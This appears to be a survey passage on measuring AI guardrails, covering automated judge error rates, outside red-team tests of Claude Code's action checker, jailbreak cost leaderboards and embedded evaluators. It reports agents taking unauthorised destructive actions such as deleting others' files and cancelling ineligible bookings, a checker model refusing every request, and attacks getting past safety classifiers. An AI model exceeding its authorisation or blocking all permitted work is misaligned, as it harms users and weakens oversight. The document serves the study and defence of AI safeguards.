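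Testers can also make a comparison worse by applying judge error rates measured on one system to another. If they calibrated the judge on system A and used the same error rates for B, B's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The gap between the two equally safe systems would grow from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler found this problem in real exam-question data. In biology, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 on answers from one model but by only 0.09 on answers from another, which was too small to rule out that the judge was guessing. Using the same error rates for all models led one biology comparison to favour the weaker model with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the difference between the judge's true and false positive rates for every model, with an interval. Checking whether models can share error rates requires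 labelled outputs from each of them, so sharing saves fewer labels than it would without the check.

The formula also applies only to the unit for which the testers measured the judge's error rates. Error rates for single replies cannot correct a success rate that counts a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts succeeds. To correct that rate, people would have to judge whole sets of 50 replies and compare their verdict on each goal with the judge's.

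### Judges on suspicious outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-labelled outputs to test four safety judges on attacks against four open models. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy varied with both the attack and the model, and sometimes fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

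These results apply only to outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. The set therefore left out most of the plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly, and it cannot be used to estimate how many harmful outputs that earlier judge missed.

The results still cast doubt on reported attack success rates, which count only outputs that a judge has flagged. According to the study's counts, people considered 1,437 of the first judge's flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of its positive verdicts were correct. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

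That adjustment is rougher than the correction above because it leaves out the successes the judge missed. It may also lower the success rate too much for goals with several flagged outputs. If each flagged output has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. The study therefore advises testers to collect several flagged outputs for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

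Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When three of the four judges misclassified an output, the fourth was right only 17% of the time. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### A stress test of judges' stability

Weng and colleagues ran their tests with reworded safety policies on 300 labelled records of agent behaviour from ASSEBench, half clear and half ambiguous, and 200 from another benchmark, R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and three other small models judged between 200 and 300 each. The researchers later had a much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, judge 200 records.

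Each judge first saw every record three times with the same policy. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts differed, even with randomness set to zero. Rewording the policy changed 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but repetition alone changed 6.8%, so rewording that kept the meaning added only 1.1 percentage points on average. It added between 3.5 and 7.6 points for the other small models.

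Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, also changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of the judges' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Judges respond far more to a real change in the rules, such as the switch from a strict policy to a lenient one, but how the policy is presented can still decide a close comparison.

Gemini 3 Flash may be a much less consistent judge than it appears, because the 7.6-point figure above excludes 153 comparisons with reworded policies in which it gave no readable verdict. Counting all of these as changed verdicts would raise the figure to 26.6 points.

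Weng and colleagues combine their results into a single score from 0 to 1, which is less informative than the separate figures. GPT-5.6-sol scored only 0.54, although rewording had no measurable effect on it beyond random variation. It lost points because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear records under policies with the same meaning. This part of the score counts only changed verdicts and does not subtract random variation, so a judge that changed very few verdicts could still do badly on it.

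The best choice of judge also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the small models to wording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second. Testers should therefore check a judge with the policy they intend to use. They should check accuracy as well as stability, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict under every wording.

### When evaluators disagree

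In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one. A language model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, instead read the conversation and a log of the agent's actions.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. To find out which was right, two people labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 conversations, and Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160. The judge matched the human labels 58.4% of the time, and the benchmark matched them 81.8% of the time.

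Im reports false passes of 39.9% and false fails of 1.8% for the judge, but these are shares of all cases, as are Said and Sani's error rates. People considered about 43% of the conversations failures. The judge passed about 92% of those failures and failed about 3% of the conversations people considered successes.

This judge detected about 8% of failures and wrongly flagged about 3% of successes as failures. The difference between these rates is so small that the correction formula would multiply any error in the reported rate by more than 20. Rerunning the judge would not reveal the problem, because it would nearly always give the same verdict.

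The most serious failures were 11 conversations in which the agent changed data although the company's policy did not allow it. In one, the agent cancelled a customer's reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, passed all 11, even when its instructions included the policy. The benchmark's scoring caught all 11, as did a simple rule that used no model and checked only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent had made one.

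The simple rule requires somebody to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, and it cannot detect a change with the wrong content. People judged the agent's decision about changing data to be wrong in 53 conversations. The rule caught 24 of these, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40.

A more capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better without the policy but became far too strict with it.

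| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden changes caught | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Wrong decisions about changes caught | 34 of 53 | 51 of 53 |
| Fully correct conversations failed | 11 of 55 | 40 of 55 |

With the policy, the judge caught 96% of the wrong decisions but also failed 73% of the fully correct conversations, a difference of 23 percentage points. Without it, the judge caught 64% and failed 20%, a difference of 44 points. The policy made the judge stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. A tester who looked only at the 11 forbidden changes would have chosen the worse set-up.

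These are small samples from one benchmark, and the two annotators worked at the same organisation. They also found the policy hard to apply, and their agreement on whether the agent had complied with it was low (kappa 0.31). The result for the forbidden changes is more reliable because the database records show whether the agent made a change.

### When an automated judge is good enough

The first reason to use automated judges is cost. In Im's study, judging all 2,160 conversations with the policy included cost $5.10, or about a quarter of a cent each. At three minutes per conversation, a person would need 108 hours. Some attack methods make up to 10,000 attempts at a single goal, so no team could afford to have people read every reply.

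Model judges are also more consistent than human judges. People get tired, and Ganguli and colleagues found that they often disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. Another laboratory can rerun the same version of a model with the same instructions and get nearly the same verdicts.

Defenders can also argue that a biased judge is good enough for comparisons, and the formula partly supports them. If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the difference between the reported rates is:

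r_A − r_B = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B)

If a judge's error rates are the same for every system and it does better than guessing, the measured attack success rates put the systems in the correct order, but the gaps between them are smaller than the real ones. With a difference of 0.6 between the judge's true and false positive rates, a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 6. This makes a fixed judge useful for tracking small updates to one guardrail.

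The argument fails when the judge's error rates differ between systems, as they did in the examples from Andriushchenko and colleagues. An update that changes only a model's style of refusal could also change the judge's error rate. Testers therefore have to label a random sample of outputs from each system and each type of attack, including outputs that the judge considers harmless. They also need a written success criterion, because without one the labels and the judge's verdicts may be based on different definitions of success.

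The judge that scores a set of attacks should not also have helped create them. Some attack methods use a judge's scores to choose their next attempt, so they may end up producing replies that the judge wrongly flags. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the language model that gave the final scores in their study had also helped run two of the eight attacks. When an action leaves a record, as deleting a file or cancelling a booking does, checking the record gives better evidence than having a model read the conversation.

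When successful attacks are rare, testers can use the judge to decide which outputs people should read. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 670 outputs. People read all 670 and find 180 harmful ones. They also read a random 1,000 of the 9,330 unflagged outputs and find two more. From that sample, they estimate that the judge missed about 19 harmful outputs, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 68. The estimated success rate is 2.0%, with a range of about 1.9% to 2.5%, and people have read 1,670 outputs instead of 10,000.

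## Independent red-teaming and outside evaluation

A developer that tests its own guardrail chooses the cases and the labels, decides which results to publish, and gains commercially from a good score. In an outside evaluation, other people make some of these choices. How many they make varies a lot, so it helps to split independence into five questions:

- **Who writes the cases?** Developers tend to write cases about failures they already know, and may have trained the guardrail on similar ones.
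- **Who labels them?** Whoever decides what counts as a failure can change the failure rate without changing a single case.
- **Who pays?** An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle, while one that sells protection has a reason to find alarming failures.
- **Who has access?** A customer can see whether an action went through. Somebody inside the company may also see logs, classifier scores and real traffic.
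- **Who may publish?** If the developer can hold back results, readers may see only the good ones.

Several groups have tested Claude Code's action checker under different arrangements, and their results differ widely.

### Tests that Anthropic arranged

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that the checker would become the default for most subscribers and described two tests by outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether the classifier would block them.

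Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Finally, Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Without such a retest, nobody can tell whether a developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the attacks it was shown.

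The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report a separate miss rate for the held-out set. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss just under 8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend to unseen attacks.

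Anthropic does not report a false positive rate for this test, so the improvement may have come partly from flagging more harmless actions. The company warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times on each set-up. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with the checker on, although the true success rate for new scenarios could be as high as about 4%.

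| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude models with the checker | 0% |
| Claude models without the checker | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex with a similar checker | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex without a checker | 19.03% |

The 0.09% matches two successes in 2,160 runs (720 runs for each of the three models). Nearly every attack on the Claude models failed even without the checker, so the checker had almost nothing to stop. The zero is therefore very weak evidence about the checker, though it is good evidence about the models. The Codex results are better evidence of what a checker can add, since successes fell from 137 to 42.

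Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. This could skew the results in either direction. Attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on its successors than on an OpenAI model, or Anthropic may since have fixed the weaknesses the attacks exploit. An attacker who tunes on the current model would probably do better, and other testers have since got attacks past the checker. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its checker by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

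### Compared with human reviewers

The checker replaces a person who approves or refuses each action, so Anthropic also measured how well people do this. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran. The checker then judged the same commands, and Anthropic's counts are enough to rebuild the full table.

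| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the checker caught 89.0%. They refused about 15% of those the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the checker's misses were also harder for people to notice. Adding one of these people as a reviewer after the checker would have stopped only six more dangerous commands.

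The human figure is probably too low for a careful user. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk. They also became less attentive, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In real use, people approve 97% of permission requests. This suggests habit, but it would also be reasonable if nearly all requests were harmless.

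Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands or how many different dangerous commands the study used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the checker's 89% is less certain than the large sample suggests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. These sessions were not a random sample, and nobody assigned users to a mode. People with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

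### An academic test of the same checker

In April 2026, researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich published a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 requests in four families: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Within each family, the requests varied in how precisely they named the task, how many items they could refer to and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, the researchers listed the items the agent was allowed to change.

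They ran the requests once each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorised** | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| **Authorised** | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| **Total** | 49 | 204 | 253 |

The checker missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and had a false positive rate of 19.8%. It therefore blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at nearly the same rate, so on these tasks a block gave no indication of whether an action was authorised. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with the checker and 29.7% without it, a difference of four tasks.

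Part of the problem is that the checker never examined 93 of the actions. They were edits to files inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows automatically because users can normally review and undo them. Fifty-one of these edits were unauthorised. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the checker missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%).

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

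A miss rate is an average over the dangerous actions in one test. Anthropic's March figure of 17% came from actions its employees had noticed in their own work. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests near the limits of what the user had authorised, and surrounded each permitted item with similar forbidden ones. They say the two rates are not comparable.

Their simulated workplace also made one kind of failure unusually common. The usual command for a task was sometimes missing, so the agent edited a file that listed the jobs or stored objects. In the simulation, removing an entry from the list counted as deleting the object. Many real companies keep such objects in a separate service, which an agent would have to reach through a command that the checker examines. Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those were file edits. Without the cases of deleting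 stored files, the miss rate would be 37 of 58, or 64%, lower but still far above 17%.

Retries may have raised the false positive rate. When the checker blocked a request to restart several services, the agent often retried the restarts one at a time, so a single disagreement could produce several false positives. More than half of the 22 false positives came from the restart tasks.

The labels are a smaller concern. Claude Opus classified the actions using the researchers' lists, and a person who reviewed 50 of them agreed on 44. The published kappa of 0.82 is consistent with a comparison across four classes, which also include whether the checker blocked the action, a fact already in the session record. Kappa would be about 0.76 if the comparison covered only whether actions were authorised. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only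 to 79.6%.

### Rules that nobody had stated

A second academic team, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), found a more important problem with the labels. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in November 2026. A program, not a language model, compared each action with the list of permitted items.

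| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The researchers then looked for the rule behind each of the 143 "unauthorised" labels, and in 132 cases found it neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, so deleting a colleague's counts as a violation.

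To test whether the missing rules caused the errors, Yang and colleagues added them to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Miss rates, which varied by product, fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false positives fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules included, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

This finding changes how to interpret the earlier 81%, which came from the same tasks. Much of that figure probably reflects cases where an agent guessed and the checker had no rule against the guess. These are still real failures, because the colleague's files are gone and a cautious system could have asked the user first. But a company can prevent many of them by writing down what the agent may touch, without waiting for a better classifier. The added rules came directly from the answer key, though, and real users would probably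 write less complete ones.

The three products' figures are not a fair comparison of their checkers, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 unauthorised actions and Codex's proposed 84, so the two checkers faced different cases. Claude Code's sample is also small. Even if the actions were independent, 13 misses in 24 would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. When the Claude Code checker judged the same 24 actions in two further rounds, it missed 10 and then 16.

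With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused every one of the 197 requests in the checker's second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks, false positives rose from 23 to 134.

### Comparing models by the cost of an attack

Some outside organisations compare the safeguards of many developers instead of examining one product in depth. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak elements into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more combinations. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than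 75% of the harmful goals in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

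A cost is easier to interpret than an attack success rate because it reflects how much searching an attacker has to do. But it depends on the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. If every attack cost the same to try, the expert would need less than a tenth of the money to find a universal one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also cautions that the cost figures assume FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices.

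For the two models in which the test found no universal jailbreak, the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. The test tried 1,000 random attacks, so up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still be universal. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be much more effective against well-defended models.

The automated judge probably made the counts of successful attacks too low. FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 Mini to score replies on three criteria, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply met all three. To check these verdicts, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 attempts. Two people independently labelled a fifth of them, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

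With those error rates, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of goals would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold. It would need to work on about 98% of goals to reach the threshold. In biology, the judge missed 33% of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. The judge can't miss that many successes for every attack, because the testers found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, their failure to find any for Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that its defences against biological misuse are sound.

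FAR.AI has an interest in the leaderboard's results because it wrote the minimum security standard that the leaderboard promotes, and alarming results attract attention to its work. According to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to address them. The same two developers had the best results in 2026. The earlier work may simply have helped, but both developers also had more chance to prepare for FAR.AI's style of attack than for an unfamiliar attacker's.

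### Private cases and public competitions

Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, publishes results from 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the benchmark items private so that they do not end up in training data. The attacks come from public competitions in which anyone can try to break anonymous models, and the company has paid more than $1 million in prizes.

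Its benchmark for chemical misuse measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who kept trying would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

In the competition held that month, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages led to a successful attack. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. If each model received the same number of messages, even the most resistant one failed more than 600 times. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success, so the average rate mixes skilled attackers with beginners. The rate is also per message, so an attack that works only on its tenth message adds ten messages to the total but at most one success.

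Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Research-First AI Security* offers red-teaming and protective software to businesses and AI developers, so the company tests possible customers and sells a remedy for the failures it finds. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that leading AI laboratories helped provide the prizes for a $300,000 challenge in October 2026. These interests do not prove that the scores are wrong, but outsiders cannot check the labels of private cases, so they have to rely on the company's methods and reputation.

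### What the testers controlled

The table applies the questions about cases, labels, payment and publication to these tests.

| Test | Who wrote the cases | Who labelled the results | Who arranged or paid for it | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's pilot | Apollo Research | Every case was an attack | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Trajectory Labs' test | Trajectory Labs | Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | Anthropic |
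| Ji and colleagues | The researchers | Claude Opus, using the researchers' lists | The researchers | The researchers |
| Yang and colleagues | Ji and colleagues, and the builders of an older benchmark | A program, using the benchmarks' answer keys | The researchers | The researchers |
| Timm and colleagues | Language models and FAR.AI staff, with outside experts | GPT-5.4 Mini, checked by FAR.AI staff | FAR.AI | FAR.AI |
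| Gray Swan | Its researchers and competition participants | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, with some prize money from AI laboratories | Gray Swan |

The tests that Anthropic arranged used independent cases, but no independent party published the results, so outsiders might not have learned of bad ones. In two of the other tests, the model that did the labelling came from a developer whose own system was being tested. Claude Opus judged actions in a Claude product, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. A model might share blind spots with a newer model from the same company, although people checked samples of the verdicts in both tests.

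Ordinary access was enough to find serious failures. Model use for all 128 tasks cost Ji and colleagues $16.09. But outsiders can lose this access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes companies that block safety research through restrictive terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. It proposes a safe harbour to protect people who test systems in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers also lack a reliable way to report jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would benefit from a reliable reporting system, but so would its competitors and unpaid researchers.

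A developer that hosts a model can record the prompts testers send, which makes it difficult to keep test cases private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need to protect their tests just as developers need to protect their models. It finds that existing arrangements protect evaluators poorly and explores cryptography and special hardware as remedies.

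### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

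OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The rules also cover conflicts of interest. The assignments are temporary and have a fixed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

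OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what the evaluators could not examine.

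An early METR report shows why that right is useful. METR could freely publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research, not guardrails. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could disclose this and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know they have to take much of the argument on trust. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

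### Whether anyone can repeat the test

Critics of red-teaming were asking for better records before these arrangements existed. In 2024, Feffer and Sinha reviewed red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, the system they examined, the people and resources involved, and what happened to the results. Their purpose was often vague. Feffer and Sinha concluded that red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". They proposed questions for organisers to answer before and after an exercise.

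Anthropic's August announcement provides many of these details, including the product versions, the number of scenarios and runs, and the model on which Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks. But the attacks remain private, so another laboratory cannot rerun them to check the result of zero. Reproducibility, which Bengio and colleagues also discuss in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), matters because a red team's result depends on its skill, time and luck. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said of the METR agreement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

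Because Ji and colleagues released their code and tasks, another team ran the tasks seven months later and discovered that most of the labels relied on unstated rules, which nobody could have found from the 81% alone. But the second team could not repeat the April experiment exactly, because Claude Code had changed and both the agent and the checker now used newer models. Published tasks may also enter the training data of later models. One solution is to publish some cases for others to inspect and keep a similar set private for future tests.

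### What outside testing can establish

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessments in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They can confirm a developer's claims, test them with an independent method and add expertise that the developer lacks. The British government's AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but values them as a check on companies' claims.

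Outside testers are especially useful for finding types of cases that the developer's test left out. Ji and colleagues showed in a simulation that an agent could cause harm through file edits that the checker never examined, a risk that Anthropic's published error rates did not reveal. Such a demonstration does not need a representative sample, because a single confirmed failure disproves a claim that a guardrail always blocks a certain action, no matter who paid for the test or how unusual the case was.

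Estimating the checker's miss rate in ordinary use requires knowing what share of dangerous actions are ambiguous like those in the academic test. Suppose the checker misses 81% of these ambiguous actions and 17% of all other dangerous actions. It would miss about 20% overall if 5% of the dangerous actions in real use were ambiguous, and 49% if half were. None of the outside tests measured that share, and more synthetic cases would not reveal it.

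Evaluators inside a company could estimate the checker's miss rate from a random sample of real actions, if their agreement allowed it. Suppose the checker correctly blocks 800 dangerous actions and allows a million others. Evaluators read 10,000 of the allowed actions and find two dangerous ones, which suggests about 200 misses in total and a miss rate of 20%. With only two misses found, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.
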